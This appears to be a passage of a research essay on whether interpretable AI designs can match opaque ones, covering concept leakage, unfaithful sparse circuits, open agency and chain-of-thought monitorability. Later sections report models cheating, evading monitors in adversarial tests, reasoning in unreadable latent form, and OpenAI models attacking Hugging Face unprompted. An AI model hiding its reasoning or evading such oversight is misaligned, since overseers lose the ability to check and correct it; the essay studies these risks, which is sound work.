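These designs are too different to plot on a single curve, but the penalty rises steeply as more of the computation becomes readable. The designs with small penalties leave large parts opaque. The Prototype Transformer, for example, keeps ordinary blocks of neurons, which hold more than half of its weights. The parity argument needs a system that people understand well enough to trust, so the multiplier for the weight-sparse models is more relevant to it than the one for Steerling-8B.

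### Equal size is far from the frontier

If Guide Labs' figures hold up, its concept module comes close to parity at equal size and equal compute. Parity with the frontier is a separate matter. By the rule used for GPT-3, Steerling-8B's training took about

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.35 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The company's own figure is slightly higher because it counts more operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used an estimated 300 times as much compute as Steerling-8B. At fivefold growth a year, that gap equals about 3.5 years of growth. If frontier compute kept growing at that pace until October 2026, it grew about 300-fold again, which puts Steerling-8B about seven years behind the frontier in compute. Better data and methods offset part of this gap, so the difference in capability is smaller.

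Almost all of the seven-year gap comes from the smaller training budget. The concept module would add only five months even if its multiplier were 2. The main training run took about 161,000 hours of chip time, or roughly $320,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A company with a frontier budget could close most of the gap by using the design, and would then have a frontier model whose last step people could read.

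A weight-sparse model would still be about three to four years behind frontier models even with a frontier budget, and much further behind with a smaller one.

### What would show that the cost shrinks with scale

The clearest evidence would come from matched pairs of models, one interpretable and one opaque, at several sizes covering at least a thousandfold range of compute. Both models in each pair would need the same data and equally careful tuning. Researchers could then measure how many times more compute the interpretable model needed to reach the same loss, and see whether this multiple, k, fell as the models grew.

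Researchers would also have to hold interpretability constant, because a design can always be made more efficient by making it less interpretable. For weight-sparse models, they could require circuits of the same size on the same tasks, or the same share of weights with a reliable description. For concept models, they could fix the share of each prediction that passes through named concepts and test whether outsiders can use those concepts to predict the model's behavior.

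The most useful missing comparison for Steerling-8B is with an 8-billion-weight model that has the same data and training but no concepts. Training it would cost about as much as training the original, which is a small sum for a large AI company. If the two models matched in loss and on benchmarks, the result would support the claim that built-in interpretability reduces performance only slightly, and would do so at almost 1,000 times the compute of the largest existing pairs.

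For designs that start with a high compute multiplier, how fast it falls matters as much as whether it falls. Suppose a sparse method has a multiplier of 500, which falls by a factor of 2.5 with every hundredfold increase in compute. The multiplier would reach 2 only after compute had grown by a factor of 10^12, which would take 17 years at fivefold annual growth. If it fell by a factor of 10 each time, it would reach 5 after a 10,000-fold increase, which would take just under six years and leave the method one year behind.

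## Whether built-in explanations describe the real computation

An interpretable model that performs as well as an opaque one has closed the gap only if its readable parts produce its behaviour. Named concepts and small circuits can misdescribe the computation even when they are easy to read. A concept's value may encode information that its name doesn't suggest, and a circuit that does a task well may not be the one the model uses.

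### How information leaks through a named concept

In most concept bottleneck models, the second stage predicts the answer from a probability for each named concept, such as 0.95 for "red wing", rather than a yes or no. The exact probability can carry information unrelated to the named concept. Researchers call this concept leakage.

Suppose that a model has to distinguish two equally common species, A and B, which both have red wings:

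1. Species A has slightly brighter wings, so the model usually gives "red wing" a value of 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B.
2. Both values round to "yes", so the model appears to recognise the concept perfectly.
3. During training, the second stage picks up that a value above 0.9 usually means species A.
4. The model can now tell the species apart, and its explanation credits the red wing, which both species have.

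*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

uncertainty about the answer given yes/no concepts − uncertainty given the probabilities as well

In the example, the yes/no concept leaves one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. If the 0.9 cut-off is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits remain, so the leak is 0.53 bits.

The leak also makes corrections backfire. If the model gives a bird of species B a score of 0.85 for having a red wing, an expert who sees that the wing is plainly red might raise the score to 1, and the model would then predict species A.

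*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested an extreme case. The model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a model that used only those values would be right 50% of the time. Theirs was right 69% of the time. They had trained the first stage, which predicts the concepts, without any reference to odd and even numbers, but its probabilities still varied with the shape of the digit, and the second stage used that variation to tell odd from even.

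Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. When those two conditions agreed, they determined the answer. When they disagreed, "yes" and "no" were equally likely, so a model using only those two conditions could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The actual model reached 0.999 because each named concept also encoded information about the missing condition. Adding an unnamed slot did not solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably capture the missing condition.

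A leak like this is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded a basketball team's name in the concept "young" and used it to predict that a person was male.

### What it costs to stop the leak

Rounding every concept to yes or no would fix the problem in the example of the two birds, but 20 yes/no concepts have over a million possible combinations, so they can still carry a lot of other information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

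A long list of concepts may hardly restrict a model if the concepts' values are not rounded. Suppose a model's internal list contains two numbers, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" have the values 2a + b = 7 and a − b = 2. Solving these equations gives a = 3 and b = 1, so no information has been lost. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) similarly argues that with longer lists, a model can probably still separate the classes as well as before once the number of random concepts is roughly proportional to the number of internal values. Steerling-8B has about 33,000 named concepts, while models of its size typically use about 4,000 numbers per token. The size of its library therefore does not ensure that the names are accurate, though a limit on how many concepts can be active at once would help. *Concept Flow Models* proposes arranging the concepts in a tree of decisions, each with its own small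 set, so that random concepts would no longer be enough to separate the classes.

The strictest remedy is to train the second stage on the correct concept labels alone, so it cannot exploit leaked information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. With only 22 named concepts, the strict model identified the species in 47.6% of bird photographs. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. The two models recognised the named concepts about equally well.

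The hybrid's training included an extra term meant to control leakage without removing it. The term replaces the named values with the correct ones and penalises the model if it then predicts the wrong species. This encourages the model to take facts such as wing colour from the named values and to use the unnamed ones only for information the named values don't cover. Correcting the concepts made the hybrid more accurate only when its training included this term. In a related design, the term added about 10% to training time.

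Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage of this kind is benign. For each species, he compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the hybrid's last step with those in the strict model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, almost as many as for two strict models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra term, only 2.0 matched.

But the five largest weights may account for little of the total. Five inputs that each contribute 1 add up to 5, while 500 that each contribute 0.02 add up to 10. The unnamed values matter, since the hybrid is 26 percentage points more accurate than the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model would explain no more and be much less accurate. That is a good reason to prefer the hybrid for identifying birds, but it is less convincing for a system that people want to trust with building other systems, because the 500 unnamed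 values could contain a dangerous rule.

Limiting leakage may not always reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the information that concepts carry about the image while preserving what they carry about the answer, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy on three benchmarks. Any loss of accuracy probably depends on how complete the concepts are, since Espinosa Zarlenga found that models that limit leakage lose the most accuracy when concepts are missing. A complete list of concepts is a realistic aim for identifying birds, but nobody has one for writing software.

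A low leakage score does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs by how much more each predicted concept revealed about the answer than the concept's true value did. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and the leakiest design 0.108. ECBM scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicted the answer from the image and made almost no use of its concepts.

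Language models with named concepts have the same problem. Steerling-8B's training rewards a concept for recognising the right passages, but it also rewards the concept for encoding anything else that helps predict text, including information its name does not cover. Guide Labs acknowledges this risk and gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The model's explanation would still correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down, but the label would be incomplete.

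### Circuits that do the task in a different way

Weight-sparse transformers avoid this problem because researchers name the parts after training, by looking at what each part does. But the search for a small circuit may find one that the full model does not use.

For *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. He then searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after "when rita went to the woods" and "is" after the same phrase with Leo's name. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

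A more worrying test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, but every sentence in the search paired a male name with a female one. A circuit could therefore predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule alone. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 of the circuits met his target on the original sentences. Many of those used the second rule and failed almost completely on names of the same gender, so anyone who trusted them would wrongly expect the model to fail there too.

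One reader of the post suggested that the search can exploit parts whose effects normally cancel. Suppose four parts add 4, −3, 2 and −2 to the score for "he", for a total of 1. A search that keeps only the first part gets a strong "he", and one that keeps only the second gets a strong "she", although the full model only slightly favors "he".

The reader proposed a harder test, in which researchers would choose the circuit and an algorithm would then search for the combination of other parts that does the most damage when switched off. If the circuit really performs the computation, it should keep working under most such combinations. The algorithm would need some limits, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

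Drori's results do not show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. He set the parts outside a circuit to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values, a method he thinks may give more faithful circuits. He also says his criticism applies to the search method, not to sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues agree that their test is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

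### Who judges the description of a single weight

Studying one weight at a time avoids the search for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested rules for individual weights. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies brings back most of the weight's effect (high "recovery") and restoring it everywhere else brings back little (low "inverse").

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, writes about 100 candidate rules for each weight as short Python functions, and a program, not a person, scores them and keeps the best one. With so many candidates, some rules will fit the original text by luck, so the results depend heavily on how much new text the researchers use to check the rules.

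| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse story model has only 1.6 times as many describable weights as the ordinary one on the original text, but 6.4 times as many on the strictest test. Much of the ordinary models' apparent readability was therefore due to chance, which is a reason to distrust any description that nobody has tested on new data.

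The pass rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. They differed by up to about 30 percentage points between writers, though sparse models always had the higher rates. The rates also depend on what the rules can refer to. For one weight in OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit, which stops the model from closing a string too early, rules that used only the current token scored −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could refer to tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Some of the weights that fail may therefore be readable if the rules can refer to more.

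### Readable parts and an unpredictable whole

A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but not how it affects the output or combines with other weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in the sparse story model that responds to verbs of speech. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and they studied the 20 with the strongest effects. Some raise the neuron's activity at words like "said", while others lower it at words like "thought" or "would", or at commas and full stops. A reader who knew all 20 rules would still have to add up the effects in a given sentence to find out whether the neuron fires, and then trace how its output affects the rest of the model.

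Small errors in describing individual parts can also add up to an unreliable description of the whole. If a behaviour depends on 100 parts and each description has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37% (0.99^100), assuming the errors are independent.

Even a perfect description of a system's parts may not be enough to predict what the system will do. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules take a few minutes to learn, yet mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually die out. People can run the grid and watch, but they test opaque models in the same way.

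Understanding a whole circuit requires a short account of how its parts combine. The circuit that tracks nested brackets can be described briefly because it works by averaging a signal over the text. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think people may need AI to make sense of them. Under Filan's condition that people must trust whatever interprets a network, that AI could not itself be opaque.

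### Tests for a claim of competitive interpretability

**Changing a named part should have the effect the explanation predicts.** Steerling-8B passes this test exactly at its last step, but only because its scores are sums, so it would still pass if someone shuffled the concepts' names. A better test is whether people can predict the effect from the name alone. OpenAI's sparse circuits pass for the chosen tasks, since switching off a circuit ruins the model's performance. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid also passes in the sense that correcting its concepts improves its accuracy.

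**Whatever the explanation leaves out should have little effect on the output.** The strict bird classifier meets this standard, but its accuracy is much lower, and the hybrid fails. Steerling-8B's residual accounts for about 12% of its scores on average, but even a small contribution can decide a close choice. Suppose "shares" scores 2.9, of which 0.3 comes from the residual, and "bonds" scores 2.7, with nothing from the residual. Without the residual, the model would choose "bonds". The concepts Steerling-8B discovered in training also count as unexplained until someone has described them and checked the descriptions. OpenAI's circuits do their tasks with everything else in the model held at its average value, but Drori's nonsense task shows that a search can produce circuits that pass this kind of test without being faithful.

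**An explanation should let a reader predict the model's failures on new inputs.** A fair experiment would ask two groups to predict a model's answers and give only one group the explanation. The comparison group is essential because people can score 90% by always guessing "yes" if the model answers "yes" 90% of the time. The same design could test repairs by asking both groups to fix a faulty model. Espinosa Zarlenga's corrections come close to a repair test, but they took the correct values from the dataset's labels. They show that the model responds well to the right correction, but they don't show that a person reading the explanation would know which correction to make.

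OpenAI's bracket circuit is the clearest success on this test. The researchers predicted that a long list would confuse the model by diluting the average it uses to judge nesting. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list would raise that average and make a flat list look nested. When they tried this, the model closed the flat list with two brackets. However, the behaviour was simple, and the researchers had spent about a day studying the circuit. Long lists also confused ordinary, opaque models of similar capability, so the sparse model's circuit helped the researchers find a weakness in those models too.

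## Whether reasoning in words can keep up with hidden reasoning

A developer who cannot explain the parts of a system may still be able to get them to work together in a way people can read. Carlsmith calls this approach open agency. Unlike the new paradigm he hopes for, it keeps today's opaque networks as components. The researcher Eric Drexler used a similar term in *The Open Agency Model*. He proposed that AI systems do much of the planning and the work under human guidance, without forming one opaque agent. He wanted to replace the picture of AI as a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may be unreadable and in effect secret.

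Carlsmith compares an open agency to a company. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but if every decision has to be made through written memos, an outsider can follow the company's plans and the reasons for them. Suppose one employee writes a memo estimating demand for a product, another writes one estimating the cost of a factory, and a third uses both figures to recommend building it. An auditor can check each figure and see what depends on it. But if the managers decided over lunch and wrote the memos afterwards, the memos would not show how they reached the decision.

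Carlsmith doubts that open agency is feasible at every level of ability, because written reasoning is already often unfaithful and a superintelligence might be unable to do its most important thinking in human concepts. The opaque parts might also work together against their owners. One safeguard is to use parts too weak to plot, and he thinks people could be fairly confident about a company of GPT-4 copies that communicate in plain text. A reader of Drexler's proposal objected that a system can drift in a bad direction even if every part behaves well, as some companies full of good people do.

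Carlsmith also doubts whether this approach can be competitive, because developers could probably reach the same ability faster and more cheaply by training all the parts together and giving them a shared memory that nobody can read. He expects this disadvantage to grow as more of the important thinking has to be readable. He hopes that some customers will want transparency enough to pay for it.

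### Why writing out the steps made models more capable

One form of open agency has so far made AI systems more capable. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and developers adopted this format largely because it helped models solve harder problems. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI's Tomek Korbak says that researchers ten years ago expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers, which would have left people with only the agents' behaviour to examine. He thinks the field was lucky that models came to reason in words instead.

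To produce one token, a transformer can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, because information moves up through a fixed number of layers and never back down. On a problem where each step depends on the result of the last, the model can therefore run out of layers before it finishes. To continue, it has to write a token and feed it back in at the bottom layer.

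Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out how strict this limit is. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of simple operations it can carry out between one readable point and the next. A neuron with four inputs, for example, takes four steps: one to multiply all the inputs by their weights, two to add up the four products in pairs, and one to apply its fixed rule. For the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion weights, the depth is at most

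11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662 steps. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole chain can be up to about 11.7 million steps long, but a reader sees a new token at least every 11,662 steps. These are upper limits, and the useful part of the calculation may be much shorter.

Training has helped keep the chain of thought informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak and researchers from several AI laboratories, explains that developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and do not grade the reasoning directly. The reasoning may therefore reveal things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga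 and colleagues, found that an AI monitor can catch far more cheating when it reads the chain of thought than when it has only the model's actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched, which is encouraging for using weaker trusted systems to check stronger ones.

### Reasoning that never becomes words

In latent reasoning, a model carries out several steps in its internal numbers without writing them down. One method feeds the list of numbers at the top layer back in at the bottom, where the next token would normally go. Another, the looped transformer, sends each token through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 layers twice and so has the depth of a 44-layer model without extra weights.

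An internal list can hold far more information than a word. If a model chooses from 131,072 possible tokens, each token carries at most

log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits

A list of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

or about 3,900 times as much. No model uses all of this capacity, since many of the possible lists differ too little to matter. But a word also forces a choice that a list does not. A model that sees two promising ways to solve a problem has to write about one of them first, while a list of numbers can represent both at once.

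The extra capacity makes the model harder to oversee. If the largest Gemma 3 model passed on 1,000 lists that people could not interpret instead of 1,000 written tokens, its opaque serial depth would rise from 11,662 steps to as much as 11.7 million. A model that loops twice would at most double its depth.

Latent reasoning may still be partly readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that researchers might be able to translate the lists into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) added hints to mathematics problems and other questions, then tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint. Whether latent reasoning was harder to monitor than written reasoning depended on the task and the monitor.

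### Latent and written reasoning compared

Two research teams have brought latent reasoning close to written reasoning in models with up to 3 billion weights, one with a method called FLaRe (*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, 2026) and the other with a method called LOTUS (*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, 2026). The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial recommendation system that replaces about 2,840 written tokens with 10 latent ones.

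| System | Task | Quality compared with written reasoning | Speed compared with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | School mathematics | 97% as accurate | 3.9 times as fast |
| LOTUS | School mathematics | Within about 1.5 percentage points | 2.1 times as fast |
| RecGPT-V3 | Recommendations | 1.3% lower on one measure, 1.7% higher on another | 3.5 times as fast |

LOTUS also holds up better at scale than earlier latent methods, which matched written reasoning in models the size of GPT-2 but fell behind in larger ones. The gap between LOTUS and written reasoning did not widen as the models grew, and at 3 billion weights LOTUS did slightly better on problems from outside its training set.

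These results come from school mathematics problems that need only a few steps, whereas frontier models work on tasks that take people hours. Running time can also understate how much computation a model does. LOTUS works on 150 latent positions at once, and increasing the number from 6 to 300 added only 30 milliseconds, although the chip had many more calculations to do.

The better format also depends on the task. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared written reasoning with Coconut, an early latent method. Written reasoning did better on arithmetic, which requires each step to be exact, and got 42.9% of the problems right. Coconut did better on ProsQA, a test that requires searching among many possible lines of reasoning, and scored 97.0%.

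Developers can also combine looping with written reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that a coding model improved most with one extra loop, and that using loops and written reasoning together helped more than the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because writing breaks a problem into steps and looping improves the work within each step. If this holds for larger models, developers will have a reason to keep the chain of thought even as more of the reasoning happens outside it.

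The savings could be large enough to tempt developers. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. If the same were true of training at the frontier, a developer who refused to use loops would need 2 to 10 times as much compute to keep up, a lag of 0.4 to 1.4 years when compute grows fivefold a year. That lag would come from avoiding loops rather than from reasoning in words, because a looped model can still write out its reasoning.

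### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Written reasoning can become hard to follow. In 2024, OpenAI trained one language model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were right. The prover was sometimes trained to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, which made the verifier better at catching errors. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for correct answers, people with limited time found its solutions harder to check. When they also rewarded it for convincing the verifier, people found its solutions easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness.

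Later work has concentrated on keeping a model's private reasoning informative, and the main drawback is that this restricts training. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the company tries never to supervise the reasoning itself. It hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good. Under this restriction, developers can't directly correct bad reasoning when they see it. If they punished a model for bad thoughts, it might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

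Avoiding direct supervision of the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked two frontier models through training and found little harm on average. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chains of thought got shorter and gave monitors less information. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that reasoning also becomes less informative when the reward does not match what developers want. Better rewards would reduce this problem, but designing them would take more work.

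Reading the text takes compute too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra model outside the company, and that this takes significant compute, but it gives no figure. Keeping reasoning readable therefore takes extra compute, but these sources do not give a multiplier for it at frontier scale.

### Monitorability since 2025

A group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025. It called the ability to read a model's reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, though an imperfect and fragile one, and recommended more research on it.

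In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. According to Kahn, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks its monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

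Two months after the attack, OpenAI released Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. Astra sometimes avoided detection in adversarial tests, though OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The company still calls preserving monitorability a core goal. It also found Astra better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new model may misbehave less often even though its reasoning is harder to monitor.

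Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they can no longer keep all the reasoning free from supervision.
2. Models have become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.
3. Better initial training has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

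None of these requires a new architecture, but Astra may have one. The Information, a technology publication, reported that part of the model is a looped transformer. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

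The decline extends beyond OpenAI. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although the model's reasoning remains legible and informative. They also note that no developer has confirmed building a frontier model that reasons mainly in internal numbers.

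### How much models can do without writing

*Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested Pachocki's third reason directly. Gould and Ward gave frontier models over 30,000 questions, allowed no written reasoning, and estimated each model's time horizon, the measure of task length that METR uses. The horizon had doubled about once a year for six years and passed 3 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In their median forecast, it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

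Astra appears to have reached the 2030 level already. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used most of the same tests and puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.5 followed chains of look-ups correctly 63% of the time, while Astra made no mistakes in chains of up to ten. Accuracy rose from 28% to 92% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku.

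The estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the tests, leaving too few hard questions to locate its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which gave a horizon of about 19 minutes on their short-answer tests. The horizon was two and a half hours without that assumption, and 9 minutes when they left out the tests that Astra had nearly mastered.

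A separate test used only problems in which each step depends on the one before. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* found that Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. This was surprising because Pachocki had said that the depth of OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra may use its depth more efficiently, or it may pass results along in a way that this measure of depth doesn't count.

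Even 40 minutes is short compared with what models can do when they write. METR measured 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least 24 times as long. The models and tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that frontier models still need written reasoning for their longest tasks.

### Whether the words match the reasoning

A chain of thought helps people check an answer only if it reflects how the model reached that answer. Davies and Bearman describe several ways it can fail. The model may settle on an answer first and then write reasons for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words reveal little about that computation. The wording may also carry information that a reader would miss, much as a named concept can carry information that its name does not suggest.

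Some evidence suggests that text can help a model even when its content is irrelevant. In tests of Astra without written reasoning, adding the numbers 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The numbers had nothing to do with the problems and only gave the model more positions at which to calculate. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a model's hidden states as the place where it reasons unless they have evidence that the written text is faithful. It also warns that most experiments change the text and the amount of computation together, so they cannot show which of the two produced a gain.

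Meaningless numbers cannot replace written reasoning on long problems, though. They let a model do more calculations in parallel, but the model does not produce them one at a time, so they hardly lengthen the chain of steps. When an answer depends on a longer chain than one pass allows, an ordinary transformer has to store intermediate results in the text, where a monitor has a chance to read them. Written reasoning is therefore most trustworthy as evidence on long tasks and least trustworthy on tasks the model could do without it, which become more numerous as models learn to do more without writing.

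Researchers can test whether a chain of thought matters by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, or by rewording the chain and checking that the model still performs as well. Even a chain that passes both tests does not provide a mechanistic understanding of the model, since thousands of unread operations can occur between one word and the next. But it does let people supervise the main steps of a long task, which is close to what Ought meant by a process-based system.

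### What would show that latent reasoning has overtaken written reasoning

The clearest evidence would come from comparing two models trained at frontier scale on the same data, one that reasons in words and a latent model that reasons in internal numbers. The tasks would be ones that take skilled people many hours, and the first model could write for as long as doing so improved its results. If the latent model did as well with less total compute, counting both training and use, latent reasoning would have overtaken written reasoning. Researchers would need to count operations as well as measure time, because a method like LOTUS can save time by doing more calculations at once.

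A company might run this experiment and not publish the result, so a test on a single released model would also be useful. If a model completed 80% of day-long tasks with written reasoning and 10% without it, using the same compute, then the words, or at least the act of writing them, would still be essential. If the success rate without written reasoning rose to 80%, the model would no longer need its readable reasoning, even if it still produced some. The same rise on problems that take a few minutes would be much weaker evidence of this.

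Outsiders would need to know something about the model's design to interpret the result. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the architecture. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard way to calculate how many unread steps a model can take. Companies could publish that number without releasing the model, and a sudden increase in it would be an early warning. It would also be an early warning if readable reasoning disappeared from the versions of a model that outside evaluators can use, although a company might also withhold the reasoning to stop competitors from copying its model.

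## Whether opaque models can build readable systems

A model whose reasoning is hard to read can still write a program that people can read. If people can read and test the program, it matters less that they can't trust the model, which is the parity argument's reason for ruling out opaque helpers. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code, have already produced short programs that match neural networks on some narrow tasks. None of these programs has the general abilities of the model that wrote it.

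### A seven-line rule for Google's data centres

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better code. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
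2. It shows these programs and their scores to a language model, which proposes a change.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It adds the program to the database if the score is promising.

Nobody has to trust the language model's suggestions, because a bad one simply gets a low score.

Google used an early version to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if some of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a seven-line function that ranks the available machines for each job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

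−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would take a tenth of the processing power and half of the memory scores −5.8. The last two terms do the least harm to the score when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines where the job uses up both resources at the same rate. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

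Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) adds that the rule had been in use for over a year. Google chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Novikov and colleagues do not give the neural network's score alongside the claim that the code performed better, but the choice shows that a leading AI developer will pick readable code when it performs well enough.

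The task was unusually suitable, though, because the rule needs only four numbers and Google could test it in a simulator on past workloads. The rule also ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a flaw could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine too small for it.

AlphaEvolve improves whatever its users choose to score, which can include a program's simplicity as judged by a language model. But users can also apply it to opaque networks. In one case from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), it raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%, presumably without making the network any easier to read.

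### Programs that play video games

Playing a video game is harder than ranking machines, because the program has to act thousands of times and it may not be clear until much later which action was a mistake. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write Python programs to play three Atari games. After each attempt, the model revised the code using a record of the play and written feedback. The table compares the results with those of DQN and PPO, two standard methods for training neural networks to play games.

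| Game | Program | DQN | PPO | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 131 lines |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 125 lines |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 146 lines |

Each program beat at least one of the neural networks, but separate software gave it the position, size and speed of every object, so it did not have to find them on the screen. The researchers also wrote starter code, and their feedback could include winning strategies. In Pong, the program never scored more than 7 when the feedback came only from short practice runs.

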